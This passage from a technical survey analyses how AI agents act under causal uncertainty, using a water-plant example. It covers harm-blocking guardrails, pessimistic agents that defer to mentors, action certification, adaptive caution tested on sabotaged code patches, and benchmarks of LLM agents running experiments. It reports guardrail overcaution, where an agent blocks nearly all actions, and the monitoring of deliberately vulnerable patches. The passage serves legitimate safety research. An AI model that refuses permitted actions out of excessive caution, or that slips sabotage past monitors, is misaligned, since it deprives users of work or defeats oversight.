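Here κ is the least that the loss changes per unit of action, Δ is the distance between the two structures' best actions, and P_err is the chance that selection picks the wrong structure. The conditions are sensible, but the bound fails at the water plant. With p = 0.6, both rules leave the pumps alone, so averaging gains nothing. Yet κ is 0.2, Δ is 1, and the last two factors are both 0.4, so the formula gives a benefit of at least 0.032. The formula does not account for the fact that averaging helps only when it changes the decision. At the plant, it does so only when p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the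 benefit is at most 0.1.

Kaptein also ran 6,400 simulations with 10 to 500 records each. In each simulation, one of two variables was chosen at random as the cause, with equal probability. The relationship was either curved or unevenly scattered, so the data could help identify the direction. One discovery method checked whether the errors around a fitted curve were independent of the supposed cause. The other fitted quadratic regressions and also rewarded a close fit. Each method ran on 100 resamples of the data, and the share of resamples favouring an arrow served as its probability. The loss was half the squared distance from the best action, plus a penalty for large actions. The table shows how much averaging reduced the loss compared with selection.

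| Simulations | Independence method | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Low cost of acting | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of acting | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Large causal effect | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small causal effect | 0.137 | 0.023 |

The benefit fell by roughly 0.05 between 10 and 500 records, as the probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. It also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.325 and 0.226 for the two methods. The set-up favours averaging because squared losses reward a compromise between two actions, and because the formula penalises large actions twice, once in defining the best action and once as a separate penalty. At the plant, compromise does not help, since with p = 0.5, raising the pressure by half a unit loses 0.05 on average, while leaving it alone loses nothing.

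The same distinction explains Kaptein's example of averaging going wrong. In it, any strong enough action avoids a large loss, but the best actions under the two structures are in opposite directions. Averaging those actions gives roughly zero, which incurs the loss under both structures. An agent that averaged the losses instead would find that doing nothing is the worst option and avoid it. The agent should therefore average the consequences of each action across the structures instead of averaging the recommended actions.

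A more serious objection is that p may be wrong. Kaptein warns that selection can outperform averaging when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, and notes that a share of resamples isn't a true posterior. The plant's records can't distinguish the arrows, and an agent that had considered slopes of up to 9 ended up with p = 0.1. If it averaged, it would raise the pressure even if its prior over slopes described real pipes badly.

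### Bounds over every compatible graph

An agent that distrusts its probabilities over causal structures can bound an effect without them. Padh and colleagues specify only which arrows are certain and which are impossible, then search for the smallest and largest effects among all acyclic graphs that fit.

To avoid listing every graph, their program represents each doubtful arrow by a number that it can adjust gradually. At each step it converts the numbers into a definite graph, finds which variables to control for, and fits one regression to estimate the effect. It then adjusts the numbers to lower the estimate for the lower bound, or raise it for the upper bound. Either a penalty discourages cycles or a sampling scheme rules them out. The running time stayed nearly constant over a wide range of problem sizes, while the time needed to list every graph grew very rapidly.

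In simulations where Padh and colleagues chose the doubtful arrows at random, the bounds contained the true effect in 97% to 100% of cases but were on average 2.2 to 2.5 times as wide as necessary. They also ran a test based on a trial of home visits for 747 low-birth-weight infants, using simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. The bounds ran from 2.4 to 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. Each bound had a standard deviation of about 2 across resamples, so even the conclusion that the visits helped is less secure than the range suggests.

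Part of the extra width is a deliberate margin for sampling error. Searches that stop at a local optimum, which Padh and colleagues also blame for the extra width, make the bounds too narrow instead, because they miss the most extreme graph. One version of their method covered only 93% of the correct range on average. For an agent that plans for the worst case, bounds that are too narrow are more dangerous than bounds that are too wide, because they can leave that case out.

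At the water plant, an agent that knows nothing about the arrows gets a range from 0 to 0.6. If it assumes the worst, it expects to lose 0.4 and leaves the pumps alone. This rule is attractive because its result doesn't depend on the choice of prior. But the agent never acts, even if every engineer at the plant puts p at one in a million.

Far-fetched structures can stop an agent that assumes the worst from acting, but they can also make it act. Suppose someone adds a structure in which leaving the pressure alone lets dirty groundwater into the pipes, which lowers the worst case of doing nothing to −5. The worst case of raising the pressure is still −0.4, so the agent raises it because of a structure that nobody believes. Assuming the worst is cautious only if doing nothing is safe under every structure the agent considers.

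The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and it doesn't protect the agent from a structure missing from its list. At the second plant, unrecorded pipe age masks the effect of pressure, so every graph that fits the two recorded variables gives an effect of about 0. The agent therefore estimates that even the worst case is harmless, raises the pressure, and loses 0.4.

### The worst case among plausible theories

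A compromise is to assume the worst only among structures that the data leave reasonably probable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a guarantee for a rule of this kind. Their guardrail checks each proposed action and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. Each candidate theory is a complete account of how the data and any harm arise, so it includes the strengths of the links as well as the causal graph. The argument has four steps:

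1. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability doesn't rise on average. The chance that the posterior ever falls below δ · P(i\*) is therefore at most δ. (If a share price never rises on average, the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20.)
2. At each moment, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
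3. The combined probability can't exceed 1. If α is smaller than δ · P(i\*), the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. While the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest probability that any theory in the set gives.

In symbols, with H = 1 for harm and x for the proposed action and its context,

P(H = 1 | x, true theory) ≤ max over the kept theories i of P(H = 1 | x, theory i)

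The data don't have to be independent, so the bound can cover an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. With two theories at the water plant, the guardrail keeps the harmful one whenever p is at least α, and the agent raises the pressure only when p is below α.

α is hard to choose because it depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody can yet identify. Suppose the agent that considered slopes of up to 9 did so in steps of 0.1. The 90 theories in which pressure causes leaks then share a prior probability of 0.5, so each has 0.0056. If one of them is true, keeping it with 95% probability requires an α below 0.05 × 0.0056, or 0.00028. At that setting the guardrail easily keeps the harmful theory at p = 0.1, and it blocks the increase that averaging would allow. With steps of 0.01, α would have to be ten times smaller, so the guardrail has to keep more far-fetched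 theories when the theories describe the world more finely.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent records. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability. After enough records, this theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof requires every theory to predict different data, so it doesn't cover the two arrows at the water plant. It also doesn't establish how many records are enough.

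Their experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 possible theories. Any payout above a threshold blew up the machine, so the agent's reward conflicted with its safety. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, and the agent was safe but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious. The prior was also correct in this test, which makes averaging hard to beat.

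Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. At the water plant, one such theory includes an arrow from pressure to leaks, which no number of records counts against. The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a positive prior. At the second plant, if no theory includes pipe age, all the probable theories predict that extra pressure is harmless, so the guardrail allows it.

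Another weakness of cutoffs for individual theories is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the candidates. Suppose the harmless structure has a probability of 0.6, and 20 variants of "pressure causes leaks" have 0.02 each. An agent that ignores any structure below 0.05 drops all 20 variants and raises the pressure, although their total probability, p, is 0.4 and the expected payoff is −0.04. Bengio and colleagues' cutoff would also drop them at α = 0.05, though not at the much smaller values their theorem requires.

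### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define the plausible set in a way that avoids this problem. Their agent takes the most probable world-models in order until together they cover more than a fraction β of its posterior. It then follows the policy π whose worst expected reward V over that set is highest:

π = argmax_π min_ν V_ν(π), where ν ranges over the set

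With β = 0.95 and the 20 variants, the set includes the harmless structure and 18 of the variants, so the agent leaves the pumps alone. With only two structures, the agent raises the pressure when p is below 0.05.

An agent this cautious may never try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. At the plant with p = 0.5, the agent will sometimes draw a world where raising the pressure is harmless and a mentor who would raise it, and it may then let the mentor choose.

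Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that for any event that has never happened before, within a chosen class of complexity, some β below 1 makes it as unlikely as desired that the agent will ever be the first to cause it. The strongest argument for this approach is that the designers don't have to describe the event, because nobody can list every way a plant might fail. The protection ends once the event has occurred, even if the mentor caused it. At the plant, it could cover a first burst main but not leaks, which happen every day.

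These theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's models. In theory, those models can include every world that a computer program could simulate, so a world with hidden pipe age would be included. But no practical method can compute a posterior over so many models, and an agent with a short list loses the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that going to the other extreme and assuming the worst of everything did more harm than good.

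A human mentor may break another assumption of the formal model, that the mentor chooses actions using only the history the agent can see, plus chance. An engineer who listens to the pipes has information the agent lacks. If she raises the pressure only where the pipes sound healthy, the agent sees high pressure followed by few leaks. It may conclude that high pressure is safe everywhere, as it would from the second plant's records.

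### Acting only on certified estimates

Certification starts from the particular decision and asks how wrong the agent's model could be about it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, compare a proposed action with a reference action, such as leaving the pumps alone, and calculate

T = S − B − ξ

S is the advantage the model predicts for the proposed action, B is an upper bound on the model's error about that advantage, and ξ allows for error in the simulations used to estimate S. The agent takes the proposed action only if T is positive. If S is larger than ξ but T isn't positive, the action looks promising but unproven, and the agent seeks more evidence.

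A water-plant agent that believes leaks cause pressure predicts an advantage of 0.2. If B allows for both directions of the arrow, B is 0.6, so T is −0.4 and the agent seeks evidence. If a trial then shows that extra pressure is harmless and reduces B to 0.02, T rises to 0.18 and the agent acts. But if B came from the model's fit to the old records, it would be close to 0 from the start, because a model with the wrong arrow fits those records perfectly. The agent would then certify its estimate without evidence about which arrow is right.

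Zhu and colleagues prove that passive experience can't show whether a bad result comes from the model or from the decision rule. In their construction, an agent has three actions and a model that predicts all of them will fail. The agent's planner considers only the first two and breaks ties in favour of the first, so the agent always takes the first action, which does fail. In reality, the third action always succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 1 − λ, where success is worth 1.

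With a correct model, the same planner would have earned 1 − λ by choosing the second action, so the model accounts for that much of the loss. The planner accounts for the remaining λ, because it never considers the third action. But the agent's history is the same for every λ between 0 and 1, because it contains only the first action and the failures that the model correctly predicted. No method of dividing the loss between them can therefore guarantee an average error below 1/2, which always guessing 1/2 already guarantees. Repeated trials of the second action would show how large λ is.

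Even accurate predictions can rank two actions in the wrong order. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, but the model predicts 51% for the second. An error of two percentage points has reversed the ranking, and an arbitrarily small error could do the same to a closer pair. Choosing the second action lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point. Model error is dangerous because the model may be badly wrong about actions that nobody has tried, as at the water plant, and because small errors accumulate over many steps. For a plan of H steps with rewards between 0 and R, Zhu and colleagues bound the error in a comparison by R · H · (H − 1) · ε, where ε is the largest error in any predicted transition. With 12 steps, rewards of up to 1 and an error of 1%, the bound B is 1.32, so only actions with a large predicted advantage pass.

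This bound is often too strict, so Zhu and colleagues also set B by calibration. They take past decisions whose true advantage is known and measure how far the model's error exceeded a preliminary estimate of that error. With 99 such decisions and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, they add the 95th smallest excess to the preliminary estimate for the new decision. The result bounds the new error with at least 95% probability.

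This works only if the new decision resembles the old ones, meaning that all 100 were equally likely to come in any order. If the plant replaces its pipes or the agent starts proposing bolder actions, the 95% figure no longer holds. For small systems, Zhu and colleagues offer a bound based on testing every action in every state. The agent can widen this bound if it knows a limit on how much the system could have changed. Without such a limit, it has to test again.

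The 5% also refers to all proposals, including those the agent rejects. If the agent approves one proposal in ten, the guarantee allows up to half of the approved actions to be harmful or useless. Calibration at the water plant would also need past cases in which someone measured the true effect of changing the pressure, and the archive has none.

In tests on small simulated worlds, accepting every action with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful choices in 5.10% of cases, and certification reduced this to 0.30%. With little evidence, the strictest certificate could reject every action. Zhu and colleagues also tested a calibrated version on language-model agents that call software tools. A second model proposed a revision to each call, and they compared different rules for accepting the revision. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

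| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's own call | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Accept every revision | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Pessimistic rule | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Consistency rule (the best rival) | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| Rule of Zhu and colleagues | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The gains are large, but the conditions were favourable. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmarks, so they were alike by design. The revisions were also much more reliable on the tasks Llama failed than on those it completed, and few real advisers are so reliable where they are needed. On one benchmark, Llama alone completed 65% of tasks, the revisions completed 67%, and the rule that chose between them reached 98.6%. This is possible only if the revisions were right in at least 96% of the cases Llama got wrong and at most about half of those it got right.

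### Adjusting caution after each outcome

When conditions change, an agent can recalibrate as it goes. Overman and Bayati do this for λ, the weight on their overseers' side-effect penalty. After each action they observe a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and update

λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

where α is the tolerated loss rate and η is the step size. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious and a harmless one makes it slightly bolder. If λ starts at 0, the average loss over n decisions is at most

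α + (λ̄/η + 1)/n

where λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the safe baseline action. The bound needs no prior over causal structures, and it holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

Suppose pressure causes leaks, the overseers correctly score the penalty for raising it at 0.6, α is 0.05 and η is 0.1. The agent stops raising the pressure once λ reaches one third, which takes four harmful increases. λ then falls slowly while the agent leaves the pumps alone, until it raises the pressure again. In the long run it does so once in every 20 decisions, even though every previous increase caused leaks, because the method controls how often the agent does harm but doesn't learn the causal structure.

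It also has the problem of the missing arrow, because no λ can make up for a penalty of zero. The proof excludes that case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty. Even if the overseers notice the risk and score the penalty at 0.01, λ has to reach 20, which takes 211 harmful increases. The proof also assumes that the baseline never causes a loss and that the agent can observe the losses. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds with limited noise and delay in these observations.

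They tested the method on 300 software repairs. For each one, a coding agent wrote three patches, and the most thorough had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the patches. When the target was 5%, the method chose a vulnerable patch 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% when the agent took the most thorough patch. But the chosen patches solved only 14.3% of the issues, compared with 29.0% for the most thorough patches and 12.0% for the most minimal ones. In a text-based game with a target of 15%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% while the reward stayed about the same.

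Overman and Bayati also raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through a run, and the violation rate stayed within about two percentage points of its target. Calibrating once on old cases doesn't protect against such a shift. But the agent adapts only after harm has occurred, and Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Ordinary leaks and burst mains

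Averaging takes the severity of harm into account. If extra pressure might burst a water main and do 60 units of harm, an agent that averages acts only when the probability of that structure is below 0.2/60, or 1 in 300. But the agent would have to know whether the probability is 1 in 200 or 1 in 1,000, and a probability that depends so heavily on the prior is far too imprecise for that.

When the risk is a burst main, an agent is therefore safer if it considers every structure that an engineer takes seriously, however low its computed probability, and leaves the pumps alone until a trial has certified the action. For ordinary leaks, which operators can repair, averaging is the better rule, provided that p reflects someone's knowledge of pipes and not an arbitrary prior. An agent that refuses to act at p = 0.1 loses 0.14 on average each time.

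## Can an agent settle the structure by experiment?

The water-plant agent can test whether pressure causes leaks by setting the pressure at random and measuring the leaks that follow. Random settings don't depend on leaks or on the age of the pipes, so if leaks are higher at the raised settings by more than chance would explain, the pressure is responsible. A modest trial can settle this even if a million records have not. The drawback is that the trial itself may cause leaks.

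### How an experiment splits an equivalence class

When an agent sets a variable from outside, the variable's effects still respond to it, but its causes do not. An experiment therefore reveals the direction of every link between a variable the agent sets and one it leaves alone (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2024, *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*). The agent may then be able to infer the direction of other links, because the graph can't contain a cycle, or a collider that the records have ruled out.

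If the plant measures pipe wear, two chains and a fork fit the records equally well. The table shows what would change in each experiment.

| Causal graph | Agent sets the pressure | Agent sets the wear | Agent sets the leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure → wear → leaks | Wear and leaks change | Only leaks change | Nothing else changes |
| Leaks → wear → pressure | Nothing else changes | Only pressure changes | Wear and pressure change |
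| Pressure ← wear → leaks | Nothing else changes | Pressure and leaks change | Nothing else changes |

Setting the wear, for example by replacing pipes, distinguishes all three graphs. Setting the pressure distinguishes only the first from the other two, but that is enough for the agent to decide about the pumps.

For larger graphs, the number of experiments depends on how many variables the agent can set at the same time. Suppose it gives every variable a different binary number, and in the kth experiment it sets the variables whose kth digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment sets one variable and leaves the other alone. Seven experiments are enough for 100 variables. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Eberhardt that, in the worst case, the number of experiments must grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, even if the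 agent plans each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. An agent that can set only one variable at a time needs more experiments. If ten variables are all linked to one another, it needs at least about five.

These counts assume unlimited data from each experiment and no hidden common causes. Zhou and colleagues relax the first assumption. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to the possible directions of the arrows around each set of variables it experiments on, instead of to every complete graph. They prove that it finds the true graph with high probability with enough experimental samples. Hidden causes are less of a problem when the agent can randomize the cause it is studying. At the second plant, where careful operators lower the pressure on old pipes, a randomized trial would reveal the effect of 0.6 that is missing from the records.

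### How fast the doubt shrinks

With records alone, the agent's probability p that pressure causes leaks settles at a value that depends on its prior. In the same 2026 paper on two variables, Lungu and colleagues prove that adding experiments removes this dependence. If the variables are linked, and records and experiments each keep a fixed share of the samples, the combined probability of the wrong graphs falls exponentially with the number of samples.

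Suppose each trial at the plant sets the pressure one unit above average for a day. If pressure causes leaks, that day's leak rate is normally distributed with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. If leaks cause pressure, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With an archive as large as the plant's, the exponents in the theorem are about 0.22 per trial in the first case and 0.34 in the second. The odds in favour of the true structure then grow by a typical factor of 1.25 a day in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Starting from even odds, they reach 100 to 1 after about 21 days and 14 days, respectively.

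The old records still matter because the agent knows from them that if pressure causes leaks, the slope must be 0.6. The trial therefore only has to distinguish 0.6 from 0. Without any records, experiments on the pressure couldn't distinguish a reversed arrow from no link, because changing the pressure wouldn't affect leaks in either case. If the variables are unlinked, doubt still shrinks only at the 1/√N rate, as it does with records alone.

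The theorem applies when effects are linear, noise is Gaussian and there is no hidden common cause. Confounding by pipe age does no harm in this trial if age explains the whole correlation, because the leak rate then behaves as it would if leaks caused pressure. But if age explains half of the correlation, the true effect is 0.3, and an agent that considers only 0.6 and 0 will find them almost equally wrong. It will then drift towards certainty in one of them by chance, as in Yang and Zhu's coin example, although the right decision is to leave the pumps alone.

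### The price of a trial at the water plant

An ordinary randomized trial avoids that error because it estimates the effect without a list of candidates. It also compares days within the trial, so it doesn't rely on the plant behaving as it did when operators collected the records. The price is a larger number of trials. To detect an effect d when the outcome has standard deviation σ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent needs about

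N = 4σ² · (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

trials, half of them at raised pressure. With σ = 1 and d = 0.6, this gives 117. If pressure does cause leaks, the 58 days at raised pressure add about 35 units of leakage.

| True effect of one unit of pressure | Trials needed | Extra leakage during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 117 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 467 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 1,051 | 105 |

Weaker side effects take longer to detect and cause more total leakage during the experiment. Halving the effect halves the daily leakage but quadruples the number of days needed, so the total doubles. At an effect of 0.2, the harm from raising the pressure equals the benefit, so the agent has little reason to look for smaller effects.

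Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the result. At p = 0.5, the 58 days at raised pressure lose 0.1 each on average, or about 6 in total. Knowing the structure is worth 0.1 per decision, so the trial makes up for this loss after about 58 later decisions, ignoring the trial's errors. An agent with p = 0.1 would otherwise raise the pressure every day. For this agent, the trial reduces expected payoff by about 8, and knowing the structure is worth only 0.04 per decision, so it would need about 200 later decisions to recover the loss. If the agent's low p comes from an arbitrary prior, it will undervalue the trial for the same reason that it undervalues a veto.

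The agent can also make the trial less harmful. If effects are linear, lowering the pressure by one unit is as informative as raising it by one unit, and any effect on leaks is a reduction. The loss is about 12 units of pumping benefit instead of 35 units of leakage. Holding the pressure at its average would also work, with no extra leakage on average. If pressure causes leaks, holding it steady removes one source of variation, and the variance of the leak rate falls from 1 to 0.64. Otherwise the variance stays at 1. By the same calculation as before, the odds would reach 100 to 1 after about 107 days. Both designs assume that the pipes respond the same way above and below average pressure, so neither would detect a pipe that fails only above some limit.

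### When nobody can undo the damage

The agent would have to raise the pressure about 900 times without a burst to show with 95% confidence that the chance of bursting a main is below the break-even value of 1 in 300. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the first burst would come, on average, at about the hundredth attempt. Where the damage would be beyond repair or would destroy the whole plant, even one failure would be unacceptable, and the agent would have no second plant on which to repeat the trial.

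The agent might instead experiment on a different variable. If it replaces some worn pipes, and leaks fall while operators keep the pressure the same, the table of experiments points to the chain from pressure to wear to leaks. It can then calculate the effect of pressure as 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 without adjusting the pumps. Zhou and colleagues show in simulations that their method can estimate the effects of variables nobody can set. But this relies on their assumption that there are no hidden common causes. If hilly ground raises both pressure and wear, replacing pipes has the same result, and the true effect of pressure could be 0.

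A test on a spare length of pipe also avoids the damage, but the agent must then assume that the buried pipes fail in the same way. For irreversible actions, experiments can reduce uncertainty about neighbouring links, but the agent must rely on knowledge of how pipes fail for the rest.

### Does competence prove causal knowledge?

A sufficiently capable agent may already have learned the causal structure, in which case its designers need no trial. A theorem by Richens and Everitt supports this for agents that perform nearly optimally under a large set of changes to their environment. The proof recovers the causal model from the points where the agent changes its decision.

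Suppose another agent at the plant decides each morning whether to call a repair crew. Calling one gains W − 0.3, where W is the day's leak rate, and the decision doesn't affect the leaks. Someone tells the agent that the pumps will run at one unit above average pressure with probability q, and at average pressure otherwise. If pressure causes leaks, the expected leak rate is 0.6q, so the best agent starts calling the crew when q passes 0.5. An observer who sees this switch can calculate the slope, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If pressure doesn't cause leaks, the best agent won't call the crew at any value of q.

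If an agent is only nearly optimal, an observer can recover its causal model only approximately. An agent that may lose up to 0.06 per decision could switch anywhere between q = 0.4 and q = 0.6, and the observer would estimate a slope between 0.5 and 0.75. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss. Links too weak to noticeably affect performance can be missing from the recovered model.

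The theorem covers only the variables that influence the agent's own reward, which is the larger gap for anyone worried about side effects. The designers of the water-plant agent forgot to penalize leaks, so the agent could earn the highest possible reward under every change to the plant without having learned anything about how pressure affects leaks. Rewards often leave out side effects, so high reward is weak evidence that an agent can predict them.

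Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, base a similar result on goals instead of reward, and it covers actions that change the environment. Their agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of every outcome of every action, with an error of at most

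√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Both involve raising the pressure many times, but one requires that a pipe burst at most k times and the other that a pipe burst more than k times. By varying k and noting which goal the agent pursues, an observer can work out the probability of a burst implied by the agent's behaviour.

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is up to 4.5 percentage points for a burst probability of 10% and up to 1.5 points for a probability of 1%. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still behave as if bursts with a 1% probability never happened. To guarantee an error below 1 point for the 1% case, it would have to handle sequences of more than 220 subgoals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals one step ahead even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

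The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, and its proof requires the agent to return to the same situation repeatedly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions, such as disabling a main that nobody can restore, so it offers no assurance in the cases where a trial is unacceptable.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions, that the agent sees the full state and that it never acts at random. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent with a higher rate could toss a coin between the two goals and reveal nothing. The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. The result therefore holds even for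 an agent that observes nothing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. In that case, good performance on recorded leak rates would not prove that an agent knows about pipe age.

The premise of all these theorems is hard to check. To verify that an agent performs well when someone sets the pressure from outside, its overseers have to set the pressure and see what happens, which is the trial they hoped to avoid. They could use a simulator, but only if they already knew which causal structure to build into it. The theorems are more useful in reverse. If an agent can't learn which way an arrow runs from its training data or any other source, it can't be reliable when the direction matters.

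### How well current AI agents experiment

Several benchmarks from late 2026 test whether language-model agents can discover causes by experiment. The largest, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a simulated system with meaningless variable names and a budget for buying observations and experiments. The agents had to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects. The study ran 6,727 episodes with 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended thinking), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1; GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview; DeepSeek V4 Pro; and Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max.

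The common weakness was designing experiments. To separate direct from indirect causes, an agent has to vary one candidate while holding the others fixed. When Liu and colleagues supplied results from such controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when the results came from uncontrolled experiments. Of the errors whose source they could identify, they trace 94.4% to experimental design in the linear systems and 84.5% in the nonlinear ones.

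That figure needs careful interpretation because most of the errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the figure doesn't account for the observations agents had collected. Every variable in these systems is visible, so a regression with the right controls can find the direct causes without any experiment. The researchers ran that regression on the agents' data and repeated the count.

| What went wrong (share of errors, linear systems) | Counting experiments only | Crediting observations too |
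|---|---|---|
| The agent never tested the candidate | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| It tested the candidate without controlling the others | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| It used too few samples | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| It had sufficient evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Other cases unresolved when it submitted | 3.6% | 3.6% |

On the second count, the main problem is that agents didn't analyse data they already had. The true figures probably lie between those in the two columns, because the second count assumes a calculation that the agents never made. A short program that made this calculation found the right causes in 296 of 300 runs. The program would fail at the water plant because nobody recorded the age of the pipes. The agent there would need to run experiments, which these models tended to neglect.

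Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because the agent could test more candidates. At the largest budget, it still ran no controlled experiment in 85% of episodes. Limiting how many samples it could buy at once raised success from 21% to 64%, because the limit happened to match the sample size that a good experiment needed. Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given written instructions, and then succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra needed no instructions and solved all 15 systems in a fixed test set, so not all current models have this weakness.

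Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), a September comparison of older models, asked for the whole graph of four to seven variables. The arrows were scored with directed F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. A classical search algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, random graphs scored 23.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Claude scored slightly higher, 36.1%, without experiments, which suggests that it sometimes replaced correct arrows after misreading the results.

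For estimating side effects, the types of error matter more than the ranking. The classical method left many links without a direction, but 67% of the arrows it submitted were right, compared with 35% of Claude's. An agent can treat an undecided link as a warning and act on it, whereas a confidently reversed arrow can make the estimated effect zero.

The repair tasks in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the plant's situation. Each task presents a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. The agent has 15 experiments to find a fix and explain what went wrong. Some systems contain hidden causes, and in others a control improves the reported outcome but not the real one. *ACED* tests twelve models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4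 31B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix and a correct explanation in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. The table shows how each model's first run went at each stage of an investigation.

| Share of systems in which the agent… | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
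|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also moved it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a fix that works | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control the fix required. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. An agent can find a working fix and still have the wrong explanation, which is worrying if it later uses that explanation to predict side effects. Part of the difficulty is memory, since agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 41% to 56% when it had the full history.

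A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. But Chen and colleagues report that the program was poor at identifying the mechanism.

None of these benchmarks penalizes an agent for the damage its experiments do. They measure whether it can learn from 15 experiments or a limited number of samples, so an agent that learned by flooding the street would still get a perfect score. The scores therefore don't show whether current agents would choose the gentler trial at the water plant, which is to lower the pressure.

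### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

A designer could have a simple program track the probabilities, since such programs are good at bookkeeping. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, have a language model propose candidate graphs and then answer narrow questions, such as whether leaks would change if someone set the pressure. An outside program picks the most informative question, takes a majority of three answers and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that 10% of answers are wrong.

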